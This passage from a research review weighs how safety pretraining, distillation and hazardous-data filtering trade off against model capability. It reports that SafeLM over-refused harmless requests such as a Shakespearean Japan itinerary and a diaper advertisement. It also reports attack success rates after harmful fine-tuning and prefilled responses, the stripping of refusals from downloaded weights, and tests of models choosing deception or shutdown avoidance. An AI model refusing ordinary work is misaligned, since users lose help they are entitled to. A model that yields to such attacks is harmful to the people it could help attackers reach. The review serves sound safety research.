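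Introducing the markers early made them more effective. A model that had them throughout pretraining revealed personal information 0.0013 times per character, compared with 0.0018 for a model that had them only in the second half. An automated attacker needed ten rounds to extract as much personal information from the conditionally pretrained model as it extracted in one round from a model that learned the markers late. Models of this size can do very little reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether conditional training would damage that ability.

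### SafeLM

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined several kinds of safety signal in SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web documents from 0 (harmless) to 5 and used the scores to decide which documents to train the model on.

| Document score | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| 0 | The original text |
| 1 to 3 | A version rewritten by Llama-3.1-8B that explains the risks or context |
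| 4 or 5 | A dialogue in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker refuses and explains why, and a "moral education" article based on that dialogue |

For example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were, with the historical fact preserved.

The complete version also uses warning tags. Maini and colleagues inserted the tag, a special token, at random positions in unsafe text, at a rate of 5% of the text's length, so that the model learned to predict the tag near harmful material. During generation, a search procedure called SafeBeam compares several continuations at each step, discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

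To measure each ingredient's effect, the researchers trained separate models, gave them all similar instruction and safety training, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of harmless math problems. The table shows attack success after that fine-tuning. It also gives the average score on nine capability tests, and the average without the three tests on which every model scored close to the minimum.

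| Pretraining data | Nine tests | Six tests with room to fall | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 42.8% | 55.3% | 38.8% |
| Score-0 documents only | 42.7% | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 43.5% | 55.7% | 33.6% |
| Refusals and moral education also added | 42.9% | 55.4% | 20.0% |

Attack success was 25.1% with refusals but no moral education. It was about 8% with warning tags as well, and about 30% when the researchers introduced the tags only during instruction training. The capability comparison has no separate entry for a model with tags, so the 42.9% doesn't describe the complete method.

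The three tests with floor effects are MMLU, where scores ranged from 27.1% to 28.8%, CommonsenseQA, where they stayed around the 20% expected from guessing, and GSM8K, where no model reached 8%. Leaving them out doesn't change the conclusion, because the averages on the other six tests are just as close together. Those six mainly cover common sense, school science and trivia, so they provide little evidence about harder reasoning.

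One possible loss does not show up in the averages. Adding refusals and moral education lowered the GSM8K score from 7.7% to 4.7%, a loss of more than a third of the correct answers. The standard error of that difference is about 0.9 points, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain it. However, this is the largest drop among nine tests, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind, so it might not recur if they repeated the training.

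The comparison with raw web text also doesn't control for writing quality, so Llama-3.1-8B's clearer prose could have hidden a small capability loss from the safety content.

### The computing behind the data

Rewriting the web is expensive. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on one takes roughly six. Llama-3.1-8B wrote about 100 billion tokens for SafeLM, which trained on about 600 billion:

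- rewriting: 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ = 1.6 × 10²¹ operations
- pretraining: 6 × (1.7 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.1 × 10²¹ operations

By this estimate, the rewriting alone used about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Scoring the documents may have taken even more. Maini and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter language model as one of their two classifiers. If it processed all 600 billion tokens, it used about 8.4 × 10²¹ operations, more than pretraining.

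Developers don't have to repeat the rewriting for every model, because Maini and colleagues released the rewritten data publicly. The compute needed to produce that data also doesn't depend on the size of the model trained on it. For a model with 170 billion parameters and the same training data, rewriting would add about a quarter of one percent to the training compute.

### When to introduce the signals

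In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained more models of the same size on the same kinds of data, using 600 billion tokens for each. The models started with only the safest documents, and the researchers added the rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never.

| Signals introduced after | Seven tests | TriviaQA | Other six tests |
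|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 37.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 41.1% |

Models that received safety signals earlier in pretraining scored slightly higher on capability tests, but most of the difference comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. This is plausibly because the rewritten documents contain facts missing from the safest documents, and a model that starts on the rewritten documents earlier reads more of them.

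That is also the main weakness of the experiment, because starting earlier means training on more synthetic text. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that timing must matter too, because safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of synthetic text. That argument is reasonable for safety but doesn't apply to capability, because the capability scores nearly follow the amount of synthetic text. The comparison also has no model trained on raw web text, so it can't measure any loss of capability relative to ordinary pretraining. Its averages can't substitute for those in *Safety Pretraining* either, because the two papers' TriviaQA scores differ by about 20 points for what should be nearly the same model.

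The best time to introduce the signals depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, models that first received them after 20% or 60% of training were the safest before further fine-tuning, and introducing them at around 20% worked best after fine-tuning on GSM8K. With SafeBeam, it was best to include them from the beginning. Introducing them earlier also made models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests under ordinary sampling, but less willing under SafeBeam.

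Sam and colleagues found some evidence that early signals change a model's internal representations. A probe on the final layer separated safe from harmful web text more accurately in models that had received the signals earlier. The effect was slight without warning tags and much clearer with them. This is partly to be expected, because the tags mark text that a similar scoring system had rated as unsafe. A model that learns to predict the tags has to represent something close to that rating, whether or not it uses that representation to decide what to refuse.

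### Why SafeLM looks much weaker than SmolLM2

A later paper, *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the finding that SafeLM's safety signals barely reduced its general capability. It compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, an open model with the same architecture and number of parameters. After the same instruction and safety training, SafeLM averaged 27.4% on four tests and SmolLM2 averaged 48.0%. Shang and colleagues suggest that safety pretraining may reduce general capability.

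The raw-data model in *Safety Pretraining* is a better control, and it took the same four tests.

| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Winogrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM (Shang and colleagues) | 26.6% | 21.1% | 5.3% | 56.7% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 (Shang and colleagues) | 49.6% | 45.8% | 31.8% | 64.9% | 48.0% |
| With refusals and moral education (Maini and colleagues) | 28.8% | 20.0% | 4.7% | 60.6% | 28.5% |
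| Raw web text (Maini and colleagues) | 27.4% | 18.8% | 7.0% | 57.5% | 27.7% |

The model trained on raw web text, with no safety signals, was as far behind SmolLM2 as SafeLM was, so almost all of the 20-point gap must come from something other than the safety data. Test settings could differ between the papers, but their effect is probably small because the two safety-pretrained models scored within about a point of each other.

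The most obvious possible explanation for the gap between SafeLM and SmolLM2 is the amount of training. SafeLM was trained on about 600 billion tokens, while SmolLM2 was reportedly trained on about 11 trillion, or 18 times as many. Comparing the two is fair for someone choosing which model to use, but not for measuring the alignment tax.

The same difference complicates Shang and colleagues' evidence on durability. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, average attack success was 0.8% for SafeLM and 14.2% for SmolLM2. Some of this gap may come from SmolLM2's much longer training, which could affect how it responds to fine-tuning and how well it can carry out a harmful request. Comparing SafeLM with its own raw-data control gives more reliable evidence that the pretraining signals themselves have an effect.

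### Transferring safety to a stronger model

Shang and colleagues wanted to combine SafeLM's durable safety with the capability of better-trained models. They used on-policy distillation, as OPSA does, but with SafeLM as the teacher. The student continues prompts from SafeLM's rewritten text, refusals and moral education data. Training moves the student's probabilities for the 16 most likely next tokens towards SafeLM's. At the same time, it trains on ordinary instruction and safety examples to protect its general ability.

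The total loss weights the SafeLM term at 0.7 and the instruction term at 0.3. Llama models split text into tokens differently from SafeLM, so for these models the researchers first matched groups of tokens that covered the same words.

The table compares students taught by SafeLM with models that had only ordinary safety training on the same instruction data. Capability is the average score on the four tests above.

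| Model and training | Capability | Attack success before fine-tuning on GSM8K | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B, ordinary | 48.0% | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, taught by SafeLM | 48.2% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 51.3% | 0.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, taught by SafeLM | 51.1% | 1.7% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 52.1% | 0.5% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, taught by SafeLM | 54.5% | 0.4% | 11.9% |

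The students became more durable and lost no more capability than they had with ordinary safety training. The table has no scores for the students before any safety training, so it doesn't show how much the two kinds of training reduced capability in total.

Both the choice of teacher and the on-policy method seem to matter. When SmolLM2 learned from text that SafeLM had written, attack success after fine-tuning was 15.5% and capability fell to 46.5%. When it learned on-policy from another copy of SmolLM2 with ordinary safety training, attack success was 15.8%. Without the instruction term, Llama-3.2-3B's capability fell from 51.1% to 47.4%, and fine-tuning undid more of its safety.

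The protection was much weaker against hostile fine-tuning. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the GSM8K data with harmful questions and answers, then measured attack success on a different set of prompts. With 10% harmful data, attacks succeeded 51.0% of the time against the SmolLM2 student taught by SafeLM and 57.4% against the ordinary one. With 20% or more, the two students were about equally unsafe. The attack success rate for SafeLM was only 23.2% with 20% harmful data, so the student had learned to imitate its teacher's behaviour but had not gained all of its resistance to hostile fine-tuning.

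The researchers also tried to transfer the absence of a capability. Their teacher was a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, and their student was Zephyr-7B, which already knew the hazardous biology. They compared the result with RMU:

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Hazardous biology before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K | GSM8K | Average of four capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| After RMU | 28.1% → 36.3% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
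| Taught by the filtered model | 31.3% → 32.0% | 17.9% | 51.4% |

The distilled student was more stable under harmless fine-tuning, but its average capability was 5.5 points lower, mostly because it did worse at mathematics. The filtered teacher scored only 10.6% on GSM8K, so the student may have picked up some of the teacher's weakness in mathematics as well as its lack of biology knowledge. SmolLM2 did not pick up this weakness when it learned from SafeLM, which was no better at mathematics.

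### Documents about well-behaved AI

SafeLM's signals mostly concern harmful requests from users. *Alignment Pretraining* instead targets how a model predicts an AI system will behave when it could deceive people, gain power or avoid shutdown. The researchers generated millions of articles, stories, research papers and other documents in which an AI faces such a choice and acts well. These made up about 1% of the training tokens for a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

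They tested the model on questions that describe a situation and offer one aligned and one misaligned action. On questions for which they had generated matching documents, the model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary data. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions with no matching documents, which suggests that the model had not just learned the answers to the matched questions. After both models had the same post-training and a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates on the matched questions were 9% for the model trained with the generated documents and 34% for the other.

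The researchers describe the capability cost as minimal. The scores of the post-trained models are less reassuring.

| Test | Ordinary data | Documents throughout | Documents in midtraining only | Documents after midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53% | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85% | 74% | 83% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 35% | 30% | 37% | 36% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 66% | 55% | 58% | 63% |
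| IFEval | 62% | 62% | 62% | 61% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 11% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33% | 31% | 32% | 32% |
| Average | 49% | 45% | 47% | 47% |

When the documents appeared throughout training, scores on ARC Easy and PIQA each fell by 11 points. PIQA has two options per question, so its score of 55% is close to guessing. Adding 1% of text about AI seems unlikely to erase so much knowledge of everyday physics. An unfiltered base model from *Deep Ignorance*, which started from the same pretraining run, scored 76% on PIQA. The post-trained models' low scores may therefore partly reflect trouble with the answer format, though a user would notice the problem whatever its cause.

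Adding the documents late, rather than throughout training, roughly halved the average loss, from between 4 and 5 points to about 2. It improved alignment nearly as much: misalignment after post-training was 15.2% when the documents came in a short extra stage after midtraining, and 13.2% when they came throughout. The late versions also used about a tenth as many documents, and a developer can train an existing model on them without repeating a pretraining run that took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

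But MMLU scores fell further with late documents, by 6 points, and the test is long enough that a fall of this size isn't sampling noise. The paper describes MMLU scores as largely consistent, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Variation between training runs could account for some of the losses, since the researchers had the resources for only one run of each kind. They also point out that the developers of their main corpus had tuned it for high scores on several of these tests, so adding almost any other text might lower the scores. A control with the same number of synthetic documents on a neutral subject would test this. A model the researchers trained on documents about badly behaved AI could serve a similar purpose, but they left it out of their main capability comparison.

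The change in disposition lasted through harmless fine-tuning but didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts to misbehave much more broadly.

### Safety reflections

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that cleaning up the training text isn't enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. For example, a warning that a certain drug causes heart failure is useful to patients, but a model that learns this may also be able to name the drug when someone asks how to cause heart failure.

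They demonstrated this with 135-million-parameter models trained on invented drugs and effects. One model never saw text that went from a harmful effect back to its cause, but it still gave correct harmful answers to 30.6% of requests when the researchers supplied the opening of the response. Removing every mention of harmful effects from the training data brought this rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Much of that fall was inevitable, since some of those questions were about side effects the model had never read about.

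Their alternative is to train the model to check its own text as it goes. They divided each pretraining document into segments of up to 100 words and had a small safety classifier judge each one. After every segment, they inserted the verdict "Safe" or "Unsafe", and if the text was unsafe, they added the type of harm. They also ended the document after an unsafe verdict, which teaches the model to stop there. The post-training data follows the same pattern, so the finished model regularly judges what it has just written.

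In 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, this had little effect on capability.

| Model | Six knowledge and common-sense tests | IFEval (strict) | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 47.6% | 27.4% | 93.7% |
| Safety reflections | 46.8% | 28.1% | 96.0% |
| SafeLM | 51.7% | 13.1% | 88.7% |

The 0.8-point loss on the six tests is small enough to be variation between two training runs. By the same estimate as before, labeling 100 billion tokens with a 0.6-billion-parameter classifier would take about 12% as much computing as training the model on them. The finished model also needs a little more computing to answer, because it generates a verdict after every segment.

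SafeLM scored higher on the knowledge tests, but it had trained on six times as many tokens. Li and colleagues attribute SafeLM's low IFEval score to severe over-refusal. For example, it refused to write an itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare and to draft an advertisement for diapers. Maini and colleagues, however, found that safety pretraining did not increase refusals of harmless prompts that looked harmful. Their comparison model had the same instruction data apart from a few tagged examples, whereas Li and colleagues compared SafeLM with models that had different instruction data. SafeLM's post-training may therefore account for the refusals and for part of its low IFEval score.

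Safety reflections made the model less likely to comply with harmful requests after researchers supplied the start of a harmful response, but only when post-training included them. The model complied with 64.2% of these requests after ordinary training, 17.7% with reflections in post-training alone, and 7.5% with reflections in both stages. Reflections in pretraining alone did not lower the rate, which was 65.5%, because ordinary post-training had taught the model a different pattern.

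Protection against fine-tuning depended on who controlled the model. Li and colleagues first assumed that a company offers fine-tuning as a service, so it can mix about 30 of its own examples into each customer's data and make every answer start with a reflection. With both protections, the attack success rate for the model with reflections was zero after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. SafeLM's rate exceeded 75% after the harmful fine-tuning, even with some of its own examples mixed in. Without the two protections, as when someone downloads the weights, the rate for the model with reflections was 20.8% after harmless fine-tuning and 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning.

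## Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Some loss of capability is unavoidable when developers want to remove knowledge that legitimate users need. Otherwise, current theory doesn't show that a lasting change to a model must reduce its capability. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much harmful and useful abilities overlap, and the companies with the most relevant experience have published few details.

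### Entangled knowledge

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against relying on data filtering to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do in those fields, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved these results, but that the filtering would probably have had to remove a very wide range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists. Anthropic preferred to screen a model's inputs and outputs with classifiers, which it can update when a new attack appears.

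In Anthropic's own published experiment, Chen and colleagues removed a third of a model's measurable knowledge of the subject without a significant loss elsewhere. This seems to conflict with Wei's claim, but two-thirds of that knowledge remained, and Wei was asking for a model that gives no real help to someone making a weapon, which is a much higher standard. Wei's claim about what a model would lose by meeting that standard is a prediction, not a published measurement.

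Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that researchers needed more evidence before changing their minds about filtering in either direction. Wei hadn't said how much ordinary science the models lost for a given reduction in dangerous knowledge, or how carefully Anthropic had built the filter. It also wasn't clear whether the tests were exam questions or realistic tasks written by experts, or whether Anthropic had run the broader experiments. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes a researcher who says AI companies keep such details private because of competition and copyright risks.

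In O'Brien's *Deep Ignorance* experiments, replacing the removed documents with extra general biology text prevented most of the damage to the model's knowledge of harmless biology. Part of the loss may therefore come from training on less biology overall, which a developer can correct. But replacement text can't supply facts that appear only in the removed documents.

For those facts, O'Brien suggested training two models. The general one would serve more than 99% of users. The developer would also take a copy, continue its pretraining on the removed text, and offer it only to registered users such as biologists. If the pretraining documents removed in *Deep Ignorance* were of average length, they contained about 42 billion tokens, so training on them once would add roughly 8% to the cost of training the model. That is also about 140 times as much text as the longest fine-tuning attack in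 that study used, so the developer has a much better chance of restoring the knowledge than an attacker does. The remaining drawback is that people who have good reasons to ask but can't get approval would go without answers.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each version of a model needs its own training run. O'Brien's proposal avoids most of that repeated training, since the two models share everything up to the point where they split. Removable modules need only one training run, and four of them give 16 possible combinations of restricted subjects.

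O'Brien accepts that simple filters will have trouble making precise distinctions, but points out that companies can debate the trade-off only when they control access to their models and have other safeguards. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can strip out its refusals, which leaves the developer with fewer alternatives to removing the knowledge.

There is now some evidence from a much larger model. In October 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed security-related data from midtraining and reinforcement learning but kept general coding tasks. Moonshot then tested whether the model could write working exploits for recently disclosed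 vulnerabilities. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%.

The failure rate doubled, but the model could still do most of the tasks, which fits Wei's report that narrow removal has a limited effect. However, Moonshot started from an existing base model, so the model probably kept whatever it had learned about security in pretraining. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But Maier reports no score for the version trained with the security data, so whether leaving that data out hurt ordinary programming is unknown.

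### Working out or looking up what is missing

A capable model might infer a removed fact from general science, find it with a search tool, or read it in the prompt. Some critics conclude that the only sure way to withhold the fact is to remove the general knowledge or reasoning ability used to infer it, which would ruin the model.

The experiment with invented drugs in *Beyond Safe Data* is a small example of this problem. Removing the harmless facts from which the model inferred harmful answers also made it worse at answering legitimate questions. But to infer the harmful answers, the model only had to reverse a stated link between a drug and its effect, whereas making a weapon takes many steps, some of which depend on experimental results that are hard to deduce from general principles.

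This argument is mainly about the benefit of filtering, not the harm it does. If a model can find a removed paper in seconds, the filter does little to stop an attacker. But a doctor can also ask the model to find a hepatitis B paper that was wrongly removed, so the filter does the doctor less harm. As models get better at searching and inferring, both the benefit and the harm of a given filter should shrink. The harm grows only if the developer responds by removing more text.

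The safety benefit of filtering doesn't have to shrink as fast as the capability loss when a company controls access to the model. In an online discussion of the modular method developed by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, one commenter argues that the company can monitor the text users supply and step in before the model gives dangerous instructions. The commenter adds that a model needs more compute to read a large amount of virology in a prompt than to use what it learned in training. Perfect monitoring would make filtering unnecessary, but if monitoring sometimes fails, filtering still helps because an attacker has to get much more hazardous material past the monitoring.

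These defences don't apply to a model that people run on their own computers, and O'Brien has become more pessimistic about that case. In 2025 O'Brien thought a model would add little for attackers who already had search tools, because they could read the results themselves. By autumn 2026 O'Brien considered this a mistake, because AI agents had become a great help even to people who already knew how to program. Similarly, an attacker with all the relevant papers might still gain a lot from a model that can use them.

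It isn't yet clear how quickly better reasoning will erode the benefit of filtering. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering became more effective as models grew, but the largest model they tested had 1.8 billion parameters, which is too small to be a good test of whether a strong reasoner could reconstruct what was filtered out.

### Robustness and accuracy in image classifiers

Researchers had a similar dispute over image classifiers. A classifier is robust if small, deliberate changes to an image don't change its answer. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has one strong feature, which matches the correct label, say, 95% of the time. It also has many weak features that together predict the label almost perfectly, but an attacker can reverse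 them with tiny changes.

Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of unaltered examples. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of them, so the classifier must get at least four-fifths of those right by relying on the weak features. If an attacker takes an example with a correct strong feature and reverses the weak ones, the result looks just like one of the 5%. The classifier relies on the weak features again and is usually wrong, with an accuracy under attack of at most 19%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. In this problem, robustness lowers accuracy on unaltered examples by about four points, however good the training method is.

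Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that this conflict depends on the attack making different classes look alike. In the standard image datasets they examined, images with different labels were much further apart than the changes an attacker could make, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist for those images. They attributed the accuracy losses seen in practice to the training methods. Their argument doesn't guarantee that any known method can find such a classifier.

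The equivalent question for safety training is whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It often can, since a request to kill a Python process differs from a request to kill a person. But a student and an attacker could send the same question about how a toxin works. A model that sees only the question has to treat them alike, however it represents the question internally. It must either refuse the student or risk helping the attacker, but it doesn't have to lose any knowledge. Information from outside the conversation, such as a verified laboratory account, can distinguish the two people.

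### A simple model of overlap

A simplified geometric model helps explain when removing a capability must damage another one. It is only an illustration. Suppose a useful skill corresponds to a direction u in the model's internal representations and a hazardous skill to a direction v, both of length 1. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. Deleting the hazardous direction leaves

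u_new = u − cv

The squared length of u_new is 1 − c². If squared length measures how much of the useful skill remains, the loss is c².

| Cosine between the two skills | Useful skill lost |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 49% |

The overlap limits the loss to at most c², however thoroughly the developer removes the hazardous direction. Deleting a fraction s of the shared part causes a loss of c²(1 − (1 − s)²), so deleting half of it causes three-quarters of the maximum loss. Once all of it is deleted, repeating the deletion at later layers does no further damage, because nothing in that direction is left.

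But durable removal may require deleting more than one direction. If the hazardous knowledge occupies ten perpendicular directions, each with a cosine of 0.1 to the vector for a useful skill, deleting them all removes 10% of that vector's squared length. This is one possible reason why TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks to make removal more durable, lowered MMLU scores much more than RMU did.

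### Shifting a disposition

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, develops a related theory for training that shifts representations instead of deleting parts of them. It represents safety as one direction and each capability as another. If α is the angle between safety and a single capability, and training can move the representations by at most a distance B, the greatest possible safety gain is

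ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

where ΔC is the change in capability. The paper defines the tax rate τ as the squared cosine of α. For several capabilities, τ is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies in the space they span.

The safety gain available without any loss of capability (ΔC = 0) is B√(1 − τ). With a cosine of 0.1, this is 99.5% of the gain that would be possible if capability didn't matter. With a cosine of 0.7, it is 71%, and a shift about 1.4 times as large would make up the difference. At that same overlap, deleting the hazardous direction would destroy 49% of a useful skill. In this theory, then, changing a disposition can reduce general capability much less than removing a hazardous capability does, and a larger change needn't reduce it more if it goes in the right direction.

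However, the tax rate τ squares the cosine, so it measures how closely safety and capability are linked but not whether the link is harmful or helpful. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any safety gain requires a loss of capability, but that is true only if the two directions are opposite. If they are the same, the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability improve together.

Young also divides the tax into a part that larger models can avoid and a part they can't. A network with limited room has to store unrelated capabilities in slightly overlapping directions. If those directions are random, m unrelated capabilities add about m/d to the tax rate, where d is the number of dimensions. For 100 capabilities, that is about 2.4% with 4,096 dimensions and 0.6% with 16,384. The other part comes from overlap between the tasks. Persuasive and manipulative writing, for example,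 both depend on understanding what a reader believes and how they will react, so a larger network wouldn't separate them.

This predicts that, as models get larger, the tax on each task should keep shrinking where the overlap is accidental and level off where it is intrinsic. Young reports no experiments, so the prediction remains untested. Earlier studies found that larger models often lose less capability, but that doesn't confirm the prediction, because some larger models lost more and none of the studies measured the angles.

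### Where real networks may differ

Young's theory assumes that safety and capability correspond to straight directions, that training makes only small changes, and that average behaviour is what matters. Young acknowledges these limits and expects safety training to reduce capability more when the safety has to withstand attackers. This exception is important because deep safety training is meant to survive hostile fine-tuning.

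*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) concludes that safety does not have its own separate directions in a model's weights. The researchers identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights, then tested the effect of removing those directions from later updates. Young's directions are in activations, not weights, so this doesn't directly refute the theory, but it is a reason to doubt that developers can easily isolate safety from everything else.

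Curvature is another problem. A step that causes no capability loss to a first approximation may still cause some, because the direction of damage changes as the model moves. Suppose the loss on general text rises by x² when the model moves a distance x in an apparently harmless direction. One step of 0.01 raises it by 0.0001, but 100 such steps raise it by 1, which is 10,000 times as much. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that curvature of this kind lets harmless fine-tuning damage alignment. Safety training could damage capability in the same way, especially over a long run. Curvature is also why Sun and colleagues say that their gradient projection preserves performance only to a first approximation.

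Real networks may also lose more capability than the overlap requires. Young suggests that safety training harms reasoning because the two rely on some of the same mechanisms. But Xie and colleagues avoided most of the reasoning loss on one dataset by having the model rewrite its safety examples in its own words. The angle between refusing and reasoning in the original model was the same with or without the rewriting, so most of that loss must have come from how the researchers taught the refusals. Sun and colleagues list other possible causes of the capability loss, including the choice of data, badly specified goals and poorly calibrated refusals, all of which developers can improve.

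O'Brien similarly says that safety researchers often fine-tune a model without mixing in text from its earlier training and then find that it forgets things, although capabilities researchers have long known that replaying such text reduces forgetting. O'Brien also says that Nemotron 3, a 120-billion-parameter model, learned from added synthetic documents and remained as capable as a version trained without them. The report is informal and gives no scores, but the model is much larger than those in most published experiments.

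### Stronger claims of a conflict

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that once a model is highly capable, training that improves capability generally makes it less safe. The argument is that capability comes from learning broad patterns, while safety depends on sharp, arbitrary exceptions that further training blurs. This could happen, but the proof sketch assumes that capability training blurs the exceptions, which is most of the conclusion. A more capable model might just as easily learn the exceptions more accurately.

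In Sun and colleagues' experiments, gradient projection preserved most of the safety gain on both models. It would have left very little of the safety update if the safety and capability gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions. Both models are small, so the gradients could still be nearly opposite in more capable ones.

According to the same paper, perfectly safe policies become extremely rare as a model becomes more expressive. They make up 1 in 16 possible policies when a policy depends on two bits of information and 1 in 65,536 when it depends on four. That would be a serious problem if training chose policies at random, but rarity alone doesn't make a policy hard to find. Any particular yes-or-no rule on four bits is just as rare, including "answer yes only if all four are 1", which a network can learn easily.

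*The Geometry of Forgetting* uses "unavoidable" in a narrower sense. It starts with an aligned model, sets a limit on how much its alignment may degrade, and calculates how much performance on a new task the developer must give up to stay within that limit. That reduction is unavoidable for the given model and limit, under the paper's approximation. A developer who trained the model differently from the start might give up less.

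### Opportunity cost

Safety training always uses compute that the developer could have used for something else. Under the scaling rule that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, using 1% of the training compute on text that taught nothing but safety would raise the loss by about 0.05%, and using 10% would raise it by about 0.5%. The actual increase should be smaller, since safety text also teaches some language and facts.

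How much a model loses from filtering depends on whether the developer has plenty of other text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested five filters that remove low-quality text, not hazardous text, on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. The filters kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the sample. With little compute, models did better on filtered text. But with at least 330 million parameters and enough passes over the data, models trained on the whole sample predicted text better than those trained on any filtered version.

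When Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words in random order to the training data, a 15-million-parameter model got worse, but most of the mixtures eventually improved a 330-million-parameter one. The scrambled documents probably helped because they still showed which words tend to occur together. If scrambled text can be useful, the well-written biology papers that a safety filter removes must have some value for training too.

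That value matters most when a developer is short of text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection might become the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, tens of millions of times the compute used for one *Deep Ignorance* model. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* removed only about 8% of pretraining documents, far less than these quality filters, so it should reduce general capability much less. The loss could still be substantial for specialists if the discarded papers contain facts that appear nowhere else.
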